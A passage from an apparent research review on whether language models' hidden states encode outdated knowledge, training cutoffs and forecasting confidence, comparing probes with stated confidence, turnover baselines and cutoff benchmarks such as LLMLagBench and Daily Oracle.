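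Part of that gap could come from telling the four kinds of post apart, but the probe also led within each kind:

| Kind of post | Past turnover | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair of an organisation | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |

On the remaining 8% of questions, where the formula does no better than chance, the probe had an AUROC of 0.777, so the hidden states contain information beyond a count of past changes.

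They should contain more even if the probe detects only a forecast. The formula treats every year alike, whereas a model's training data may mention term limits, scheduled elections, planned retirements or a coach's losing streak. In September 2022, Pennsylvania governor Tom Wolf was in his second consecutive term, the maximum the state allows, and the election for his successor was two months away. The formula gives a change by January 2024 a probability of 18%, but a reader of the news would have put it close to 100%.

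The same reasoning can explain the 0.777. A post with no recorded change may still have a fixed term that is about to end.

A stronger baseline would predict from the question how long its answer will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, built such a system from BERT, a small older language model. The system learned typical durations from a database of dated facts and from news articles. On real search queries whose answers can change, it predicted the duration to within three years 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration. Using these predictions to lower the confidence of a question-answering system cut its calibration error by 50% to 60%.

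A system of this kind, trained on the drift labels and given each model's cutoff, would show how much the hidden states add beyond the text. The gain may be modest. In the usual experiments, where a model writes out an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer did as well as the hidden states or better. Labels assigned by rough rules could also create an apparent signal in the hidden states that survived tests of transfer.

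The drift probe is useful in practice whichever explanation is right. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can look up 20% of questions in a dated database and must rely on the model for the rest. Each method chose which questions to look up:

| Method of choosing | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement in meaning among sampled answers | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
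| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Past turnover | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the drift probe, 73.0% with first-token entropy and 71.7% with random choice. The simulation assumes that every lookup returns the right answer. First-token entropy does much better here than an AUROC near 0.5 would suggest, so the two tests may not count the same facts as outdated. For posts with no earlier change, first-token entropy's 44% was close to the drift probe's 48%.

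### The same question for models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues ran a version of the transfer test set out at the beginning, which checks whether a probe's reading changes with the cutoff while the question stays the same. For each pair of models, they selected questions where the holder of the post had changed between the two cutoffs, gave both models identical prompts, and scored each model with its own drift probe.

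Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are one such pair for the Pennsylvania question, since Shapiro took office after the first model's cutoff and before the second's. Across 12 pairs of models, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score was between 0.975 and 0.998. Because the name, the post and the year are the same for both models in a pair, Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the probe measures each model's own state of knowledge.

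The prompt could produce this result, but so could differences between the two probes. Every question in the comparison counts as drifted for the earlier model and as stable for the later one. Each probe was trained on its own model's labels, so the two learned to give opposite answers to questions like these. Two classifiers trained only on the text of the questions, one with Llama-2's labels and one with Llama-3.1's, would also disagree about Pennsylvania in 2023. The first would learn that questions about recent years are often drifted, and the second would learn that questions about 2023 never are.

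The turnover formula would often give the right order too, because more time has always passed since the earlier cutoff. For a question about Pennsylvania in January 2025, with changes counted from September 2002, it gives 0.30 for Llama-2 and 0.18 for Llama-3.1.

It is also unclear how many of the questions were new to the probes. The comparison between Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 used 985 questions, but a held-out fifth of the 3,511 would be only about 700. Unless the researchers scored each question with probes that had not trained on it, some of the agreement comes from the probes reproducing their training labels. That would help explain why a method with an average AUROC of 0.87 on new facts almost never gets the order wrong here.

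A cleaner control would train two probes on Llama-2's hidden states, one with Llama-2's drift labels and one with Qwen-2.5's. The model's stored knowledge would then be the same for both probes. If they still disagreed in 99% of comparisons, the difference in labels would be enough to explain the original result. If they disagreed much less, differences in the two models' stored knowledge would have to explain the rest.

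Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a related control for correctness in *Masked by Consensus*. They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Three of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were the same or nearly the same as those in the drift study.

On full sets of factual questions, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A model's hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about its own accuracy that another model's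 lack, but this is a small part of what a probe can read. The drift study does not show how large that part is for outdated facts.

The cutoff dates are another problem. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs, from different phases of training, and that these can differ considerably from the release date. Elbadry and colleagues use September 2023 as the cutoff for Mistral-7B and June 2024 for Gemma-2-9B, but the models were released in those months, so their training data must have ended earlier.

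Even so, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose assumed cutoffs are only three months apart, gave one of the clearest separations, 0.992 on 128 questions. If Mistral's knowledge fades some months before September 2023, such a sharp separation is more likely to come from the labels than from the model.

The researchers tested how uncertain dates affect training, using an extended set of 18 kinds of fact. They dropped every training fact whose label would change if the cutoff were up to 12 months earlier or later. This removed 29% of the facts, and AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.840. The probe therefore needs only a rough cutoff, which helps in practice, but a forecast of turnover would also need only a rough cutoff.

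The tense experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues avoids most of these difficulties. They measured the models' own verb choices without fitting anything to cutoff-specific labels, so the boundary's shift from one model to another had to come from the models. A comparable test for drift would train a single probe on changes before the cutoff, such as posts that got a new holder between 2015 and 2020, and check whether its scores on later questions moved with the cutoff.

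### What the interventions changed

Elbadry and colleagues also changed hidden states directly. They first traced how the year in a question affects the answer. They gave a model the same question about two years with different right answers, and copied single hidden states from one run into the other. Copying the hidden state at the name of the place or organisation restored the original answer in Llama-2 and Mistral, but in the other four models this worked only at the last position of the prompt. So models use the year to choose among the holders they learned in training, but we can't infer from this experiment how they handle changes missing from their training data.

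A second analysis measured how much each layer adds to the chosen answer. The pattern across layers was very similar for stale recall and confabulation, with correlations of 0.815 to 0.997. Models seem to produce outdated names in much the same way as made-up ones, which fits the finding that confidence is a poor way to tell them apart.

To test whether models use a staleness signal, the researchers took the average difference between hidden states for stale-recall and stable-correct answers about heads of government. Removing this direction changed few answers or none:

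| Model | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 300 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 of 237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 of 275 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 of 258 |

Adding the direction had a clearer effect. The added vector was as large as a typical hidden state. On stale-recall questions, it lowered the score of the outdated name in all five models tested and raised the score of the right name by between 0.03 (Llama-2) and 4.04 (Gemma-2-9B). These are raw scores, before the model converts them into probabilities.

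On stable-correct questions, the same push lowered the score of the right answer and, in three of the five models, raised the scores of earlier holders, so it does not simply lead a model to correct outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues therefore interpret the direction as competition between possible holders of a post.

The direction used in the interventions is also different from the one the drift probe reads. The cosine between the two averaged 0.063 and never exceeded 0.135, so the interventions provide no evidence that a model relies on the probe's signal when it answers. A test of that would move hidden states along the probe's own direction and check whether the model more often mentions its cutoff, hedges, or offers to search.

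### Change expected or change known

The drift probe clearly passes only one of the four tests, readability. It is partly specific, since confidence and date words explain little of its output, but nobody has ruled out that it tracks how likely a post is to change hands. It transfers to new facts and new wording. The labels leave it uncertain whether the probe follows each model's knowledge, and there is no evidence that the models use the signal it detects.

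The simplest explanation is that the probe detects whether the model expects a fact to change. Models do appear to represent this kind of property. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that change over time with facts that don't, and found differences in six models' hidden states and in their confidence. All the facts in the drift study can change, so the probe would need a finer version of this signal that also reflects how long the current holder is likely to stay.

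The probe does better on facts with more relevant text, which supports this reading. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the holders of each post appear close to a date or a word such as "former" or "until" in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. A model trained on more text about when people take and leave office should be better at predicting the next change. Leaked text from after the stated cutoff would produce the same pattern, though, because it is also more likely to cover prominent posts. These models were not trained on Dolma, so the counts only approximate how often such mentions appeared in their training data.

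Hidden states might also reflect when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts one after another, with invented names in place of real ones. A linear probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. When they trained the model again on an earlier set, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the direction that tracked training order.

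If something like this happens with ordinary training text, a model might represent a governor it last encountered long ago in training differently from one it encountered recently, and the older information is more likely to be out of date. But developers usually mix text from different years during most of training, so the order in which a model learns facts need not match the order of events. After 30 further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, the accuracy of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' probe fell to about 63%. A signal of training order could contribute to the drift probe's success but probably doesn't explain most of it.

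A sharper test would pair coaches who had similar contracts and records at the cutoff, but only one of whom died or resigned without warning soon afterwards. Text from before the cutoff could not reveal which one, so a probe that detects the model's expectations should give both about the same score. If it reliably picked out the coach who left, that would suggest leaked text or a flaw in the labels. The probe should do much better on changes with a known date, such as the end of Duda's second term.

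Testing the probe on questions about the future would show whether it can distinguish events that happened after the model's cutoff from events that are still unresolved. Elbadry and colleagues took their timelines from Wikidata in April 2026, so every change they label had already happened. A model with a June 2024 cutoff has good reason to expect someone other than Duda to be president of Poland in 2026. It has good reason to expect someone other than Joe Biden to be president of the United States in 2030 too, since Biden could have served until January 2029 at the latest. A probe that detects whether the model expects a change should give both questions a high score, even though only the Polish one has an answer so far.

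## Internal and stated confidence in forecasts

Elbadry and colleagues wrote their questions about office-holders after every answer was on record. For a forecasting question, such as who will win in 2028, the model must put a probability on an outcome that its training text doesn't contain. The best AI systems now do this about as well as very good human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding forecasting records. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

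### A forecasting model and its questions

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence a forecasting model states with the confidence a probe reads from its hidden states. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The company Eternis made it from the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that turn out to be right.

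The questions come from a public collection called OpenForesight. A typical prompt contains a question, some background, the rules for settling it and five news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and the probability that this answer is correct. A truth probe instead scores a fixed claim.

The events happened after the training cutoff but had already been resolved, because the researchers needed known outcomes to score the forecasts. The events also involve very different amounts of chance. One test question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence would first appear in court in June 2025, and the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court. Another asks which stadium would host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge that August, and the answer is Brugge's home ground. Someone who knew the English courts and the draw could have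 been nearly certain of both answers, but not of the match's score.

The forecasting model was overconfident. It was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 50%. Sarfati and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%. Average stated confidence stayed near 50%, so it did not reflect how much the model's answers disagreed.

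### Pooling hidden states

Most of the probes described so far read the hidden state at a single token. Sarfati and colleagues used probes that combine the hidden states of all the tokens up to some point, which is called pooling. They tried three methods:

- Mean pooling averages the hidden states.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average and learns the weights, so that a few tokens can count for most of the result.
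- Covariance pooling computes two sets of 64 weighted sums for each token, multiplies every sum in one set by every sum in the other, and averages each of the 4,096 products over the tokens.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and two weighted sums are each 1 at the first token and −1 at the second. Both average 0, so mean pooling loses them, but their product is 1 at both tokens. A covariance probe can therefore use the fact that two quantities rise and fall together, which makes it more flexible than an ordinary linear probe.

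The last step is the same as in an ordinary linear probe. Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe on one attempt by the model at each training question, to predict whether the model's answer would prove correct. They tested each probe on ten attempts at each of 302 new questions.

The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21, read late in the model's reasoning, from 756 combinations of three pooling methods, 36 layers and seven reading points. They seem to have compared the combinations on the same test questions they used for their reported results, so the published figures may slightly overstate this probe's performance.

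### Equal ranking, better calibration

The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. The two ranked correct answers above incorrect ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time.

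AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every 93% with 70% and every 75% with 44% keeps the order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but it corrects the calibration of both groups. The gain also shows in the Brier score. For a group of answers with stated confidence p, of which a share a is correct, the average score is

(p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The correction removes the first term, which improves the 93% group from 0.263 to 0.210 and the 75% group from 0.343 to 0.246. The second term remains because answers within a group still have the same confidence whether they are right or wrong.

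The probe seems to use the same information as the stated confidence but put it on a better scale. Equal AUROCs don't prove this, since two scores can rank equally well while making different mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study by Miao and Ungar in which the direction of an accuracy probe was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence, but as with the drift probe, such angles are weak evidence. A more informative test would combine the probe's score with the stated confidence and check whether the AUROC rises well above 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues don't report one.

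They also don't report results for the simplest alternative to a probe, recalibrating the stated confidence. A researcher with a few hundred past forecasts can fit a curve from stated confidence to the share that came true. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Neither needs access to hidden states. The probe's scale was fitted to thousands of outcomes, but the stated confidence in the forecasting comparison was not corrected this way.

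Recalibration would probably close much of the gap, as it did in the same paper's mathematics experiment. There, recalibrated stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, and the probe had 0.143. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a probe had the lowest calibration error of six confidence measures before any correction. After Platt scaling, measures based on the model's output became much more competitive, and the best had a Brier score of 0.187, compared with 0.184 for a linear probe.

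*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) supports the same conclusion for ranking. It used a probe of a model's hidden states to predict where shortcuts would affect the model's answers to physics problems, and compared the probe with a simple entropy score fitted to the same labels. The entropy score reached an AUROC of 0.727. The probe's was 0.033 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show which is better. The paper recommends this kind of fitted comparison as the default, because it shows whether reading hidden states improves predictions enough to justify the extra work.

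The probe may stay better calibrated than stated confidence on new material. Without retraining, it had a calibration error of 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, the errors were 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. But recalibrating stated confidence with a curve fitted on the original questions might have worked just as well.

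The gap between probe and stated confidence also appears on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that linear probes were far better calibrated than stated confidence on four sets of such questions. Those probes did not detect wrong answers that a model gives consistently. This is a serious weakness for post-cutoff events, where a model may, for example, always name Andrzej Duda as the president of Poland in 2026.

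### Two models without forecasting training

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Zhipu AI models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training the models to forecast. This time, they used separate validation questions to choose the layers and pooling methods.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |
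| Calibration error, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| Probe's AUROC advantage without leaks | 0.055 | 0.110 |
| 95% interval for that advantage | −0.006 to 0.111 | 0.069 to 0.149 |

In these models the probe also ranked answers better, which rescaling alone can't achieve. Some of that advantage arose because the models often wrote a draft answer or a probability in their reasoning, where the probe could pick it up. The last two rows exclude such attempts. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of 2,960 attempts remain and the interval includes zero, so the probe may have no real advantage in ranking. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 attempts remain and the advantage is clear.

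The hidden states of GLM-4.5-Air therefore contain information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. Rounding could explain part of this difference. If a model only ever writes 70%, 80% or 90%, its stated confidence can't rank answers given the same percentage, while a probe can because its scores are finer.

Another problem is that GLM-4.7-Flash's training data may include some of the outcomes, since the model was released in early 2026 and the example questions from the test set were settled in the summer of 2025. For those questions, it would be recalling facts rather than forecasting.

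### Confidence before any reasoning

In the forecasting model, probes that read only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the chosen probe reached after reading most of the reasoning. The prompt is the same for all ten attempts at a question, so these probes give every attempt the same score. They can predict which questions the model will tend to get right, but they can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

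Similar signals exist for tasks with settled answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted whether a model would succeed before it generated anything, and found that long reasoning made this harder for linear probes. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, AUROC was 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network. The forecasting model's reasoning appears to change its answers much less.

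Sarfati and colleagues tested this directly on a larger sibling, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They added an empty block of reasoning after the prompt, which forced the model to answer at once, and compared the result with its normal behaviour:

- The forced answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of Al Jazeera questions.
- Stated confidence with and without reasoning had rank correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78 on the same three sets.
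- Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points.

When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. Reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the leading candidate.

The forced answer also gives a distribution over candidates, and the researchers measured its spread with entropy. In the third of questions with the lowest entropy, the model was right 54% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it, compared with 35% and 39% in the middle third and 9% and 13% in the highest third. A classifier that used this spread to skip reasoning on the easy questions cut the generated text by 30% to 47% without a measurable loss of accuracy.

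Sarfati and colleagues suggest searching for more evidence on questions with a wide spread, though they didn't test this. The articles for these questions contained the right answer in 5% of cases, compared with about 15% for questions with a narrow spread. But a wide spread doesn't show that a search would help, since it could come from a missing fixture list, which a search might find, or from an election whose candidates the parties haven't chosen yet.

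### Influential evidence that the reasoning omits

If a model's written reasoning reliably gave the basis of its forecast, a user could tell from it whether the model was uncertain because it lacked a document or because the event was still undecided. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the reasoning is reliable in this way by removing news articles, one at a time, from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They measured how much the forecasting model's stated probability and written reasoning changed.

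The probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs on the same prompt. Overall, changes in probability and changes in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

The 23% may overstate how often the model's reasoning fails to reflect an influence on its forecast. Each probability is an average over three runs. If stated probabilities varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, chance alone would produce a shift of more than 5 points in about 38% of comparisons, compared with the 35% observed. The measure of reasoning is also based on overlap in words and characters, so it could easily miss a change from "likely" to "unlikely", which matters more than most rewording.

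A probe tracked changes in the forecast better than the text did. The researchers pooled these comparisons with 489 others in which they had inserted a misleading article. Changes in the probe's score and in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.57 and went in the same direction in 84% of cases. For the 107 removals that left no trace in the reasoning, they did so in 79%. This agreement suggests a real internal change rather than sampling noise, unless the probe was applied to the same runs that produced the noise.

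The model adopted the false evidence in the inserted article and openly cited it for 81% of the questions, and it considered and rejected the article for only 15%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence. Its confidence in a forecast may therefore depend a good deal on what the supplied text appears to show.

### Answers already in the articles

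The main difficulty in interpreting the forecasting results is that they depend on the retrieved articles. The forecasting model was correct 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the right answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the prompt contains a likely answer. Such a score would reflect reading comprehension and would be little evidence of how models represent the future.

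A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the signal. Suppose the articles contain the answer for 10% of questions, and the model is right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 36%, close to the observed 37%. The articles would contain the answer for a quarter of the questions it got right and under 2% of those it got wrong. A score that reflected only whether the articles contained the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.62, well below 0.76.

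Articles can also help without containing the answer, for instance by ruling out some candidates, so reading comprehension could account for more than this. The prompts for the Sky Sports questions include no retrieved articles, and the probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on them. Its calibration advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on finding answers in the prompt, but better calibration doesn't show that the probe ranks those forecasts well.

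A cleaner test would measure the probe's AUROC only on questions whose articles don't contain the answer. An even better one would also sort those questions by predictability, perhaps using prediction market prices from the day of the forecast. The question about the rapper's court hearing and a question about a football score would then no longer count as the same kind of uncertainty.

### The same method in mathematics

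Competition mathematics problems provide a comparison that doesn't involve chance, because each has one fixed answer. Sarfati and colleagues trained new probes on Qwen3-8B's attempts at 3,999 problems and tested them on 580 attempts at harder ones. They used the original Qwen3-8B and a version they had trained further to improve its stated confidence. The alternatives in the table are the best scores that didn't use hidden states, including recalibrated ones.

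| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best alternative | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Trained for calibrated confidence | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The same general method works for settled answers, and it ranks them better than it ranks forecasts. Chance limits how high the AUROC for forecasts can go, so the gap doesn't show that the model's internal signal is weaker for future events.

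Suppose that half of a model's forecasts have an 80% chance of being right and the other half 20%, and that a probe recovers these chances perfectly. The first half will contain 80% of the correct forecasts and 20% of the incorrect ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. No probe that uses only information available at the time of the forecast can do better. An AUROC of 0.76 for forecasts could therefore be close to the limit or far from it, depending on how predictable the questions were.

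Chance also makes individual outcomes poor labels. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is 1/6, which has an average Brier score of 0.139. A forecast of 0 has a worse average, 0.167, but scores better on five rolls out of six.

Levy simulated how random outcomes affect training by treating the answers to arithmetic problems as probabilities, drawing yes-or-no outcomes from them, and rewarding a small model according to those outcomes. In one run, the model did nearly as well as when the exact answers were used as labels. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model that had received no feedback on correctness. A probe trained on thousands of forecasts can average out much of this noise, but a small set could give a misleading result.

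The label also doesn't indicate the kind of uncertainty. If a model is right half the time about Nebraska villages and half the time about die rolls, training pushes the probe to score both at 0.5, even if the model's hidden states for the two differ in every other respect.

### Moving a probe between forecasts and settled questions

A more direct test would be to train a confidence probe on settled questions and apply it to forecasts, or the reverse. Sarfati and colleagues trained separate probes for forecasts and for mathematics but did not apply the probes from one domain to the other. No other published study appears to have run such a test either.

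In the closest experiment, reported in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) trained probes to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, then used them to predict whether three models answered hard science questions correctly. They tested each model on two datasets, using hidden states from before and after the answer. The AUROC was below 0.6 in 11 of the 12 cases.

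The ambiguity probes nevertheless had lower calibration error in eight of the 12 than probes trained on questions so easy that the models got nearly all of them right. Those probes predicted success on almost every question. The ambiguity probes gave lower scores, which were closer to the models' real accuracy but did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A transfer test that reported only calibration could therefore be misleading.

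Hager and colleagues call this ambiguity aleatoric, a label open to the same objection as in the study of vague medical questions. Their result suggests that a signal for ambiguity isn't also a signal for lack of knowledge. It doesn't show how either signal relates to events that haven't happened.

Transfer is unreliable even among questions with settled answers. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a correctness direction on trivia questions and applied it to school mathematics problems, where it performed near chance regardless of how many trivia questions it was trained on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) moved probes from trivia to two other factual datasets and found some transfer, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74 for its best type of probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that a probe's ranking carried over from factual questions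 to mathematics but its probabilities did not.

If a trivia probe failed on forecasts, the cause might therefore just be the change of subject. Testing this would require trivia, mathematics and forecasting questions in the same format, without news articles. Eternis-Forecaster 8B would be a convenient model because it can answer all three. A researcher would train one probe on each kind of question and test it on the other two. The drop in AUROC from trivia to mathematics would show the effect of changing the task when every answer is fixed. Only a clearly larger drop from trivia to forecasts would suggest that confidence about the future works differently. The researcher would also have to estimate how much chance limits the AUROC for forecasts, because it should be lower even if the model uses the same signal for all three.

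Successful transfer would show that one confidence signal covers both facts and forecasts. The model could still have a separate signal for why it is unsure. Researchers could look for one by training a second probe to distinguish trivia answers from forecasts with matching confidence scores, using the controls for dates, tense and topic described earlier.

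## Accuracy and confidence on either side of the cutoff

Researchers can also look for a difference at the cutoff in models' answers rather than their hidden states. They ask the same kind of question about successive months and measure accuracy and confidence. Accuracy should fall at the cutoff. If confidence falls too, the model has some indication that it lacks the relevant knowledge. That alone wouldn't show that the model treats the Polish election differently from the Nebraska village, since a general signal of doubt could produce the same drop.

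### Early evidence from changeable facts

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues ran an early version of this test on T5, a Google language model. They trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018, then gave it 86 unfinished sentences about later years and measured the entropy of its answers. The missing word was always a country or a large American city. Some answers never change, such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Others change every few years, such as the city an athlete plays in, or nearly every year, such as the host city of the NBA All-Star Game.

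In the models trained on equal amounts of news from each year, entropy rose as the sentences were dated further into the future, and it was highest for the answers that change most often. A comparison model without the news training had low entropy for every year and every type of answer but poor accuracy on later facts, so Dhingra and colleagues describe it as confidently incorrect. Whether a model's confidence falls after the cutoff therefore seems to depend on what it learned in training about how facts change.

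But rising entropy doesn't prove that the models registered a cutoff. In a related test, confidence in an answer that was right in 2018 fell for every later year. In the model trained with dates attached to the news, confidence fell faster for facts that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020. Predicting that answers change over time would also produce this pattern, as it would for the drift probe. The entropy also partly reflects how many answers are possible.

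### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

To test for a drop at the cutoff, researchers first need to know where the cutoff is. *LLMLagBench* estimates it from 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, chosen so that nobody could have answered them reliably beforehand. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the right one, and an algorithm looks for dates at which the average score drops. Many models have two such dates:

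| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured drops | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
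| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

The cutoff dates that developers give are usually within a few months of the last drop, but for gpt-oss-120b the gap is ten months. The dates that models give are less reliable, possibly because models learn them largely from fine-tuning data, as OLMo2-1B appears to learn the current year.

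A single cutoff date can mislead because a model's knowledge can decline in stages. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that, while its refusal rate rose from 29% to 47% and then 95%. Between the two drops, the model could still answer some questions. It may have learned about one event from 2024 and not another, depending on how much coverage each received.

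Refusal rates also depend on training. Gemma 3 27B declined 46% of questions after its last drop, but the 4B version declined only 13% and mostly gave wrong answers. A version of Mistral Small that other developers had trained further attempted many questions about events after its cutoff, while the original refused nearly all questions about 2025. A refusal therefore shows that a model has learned to decline such questions, but a low refusal rate doesn't show that its hidden states lack the distinction.

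### A sharp or gradual boundary

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) found a more gradual decline. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, turns each day's news into forecasting questions, such as which streaming service will carry a film by May 2024. It has about 31,500 questions from 2020 to 2024, including many whose answers were probably in the models' training data.

GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 71% for 2021, 67% for 2022, 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024. The decline began before the model's stated cutoff of April 2023 and continued after it. Dai and colleagues report average yearly changes before and after the cutoff for five models and two question formats. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4% a year before the cutoff and 19% a year after it, but on true-or-false questions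 the yearly decline slowed from 6% to 2%.

The two benchmarks' methods may explain part of the disagreement. The algorithm in *LLMLagBench* fits a series with flat segments separated by steps, so a steady decline could appear as two or three drops. Dai and colleagues smooth their curves with a five-month average, which would make a sudden drop look gradual. They also count refusals as errors, which pushed the accuracy of two Mistral models on true-or-false questions below the 50% expected from guessing.

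Missing knowledge may not explain all of the decline. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, although their cutoffs differ. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training data covers earlier years more heavily, but later questions could also be harder. Most models did somewhat worse on later questions even when the prompt included the article containing the answer, which Dai and colleagues attribute to outdated internal representations. Without a measure of how hard the questions are for people, it is difficult to separate this explanation from the possibility that later questions are harder.

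### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Forecasting researchers want test questions whose answers aren't in a model's training data, but fewer past events qualify with each new model. One workaround is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared this simulated ignorance with true ignorance, where the event happened after the model's cutoff.

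Nine models answered about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Around 200 of the events came before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and around 275 after the latest. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If they could do that, they should have scored about equally on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

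Differences in question difficulty don't explain the gap. Human forecasters on Metaculus, scored on their predictions from each question's first two weeks, had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. These averages probably come from prompts without the instruction, since the gap was only about 0.07 with it.

Li and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff around the turn of 2025 and GPT-5.1's in September 2024, so questions from the last three months of 2024 test simulated ignorance in DeepSeek and true ignorance in GPT-5.1. On those questions, DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204.

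A forecaster who always assigned 63% probability to the correct outcome would score about 0.136, and one who always assigned it 55% would score about 0.204. On events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek isn't generally the better forecaster. If DeepSeek assigned 100% probability to the correct outcome for some late-2024 events and scored its usual 0.23 on the rest, it would need to do so for about 41% of the late-2024 events to reach 0.136.

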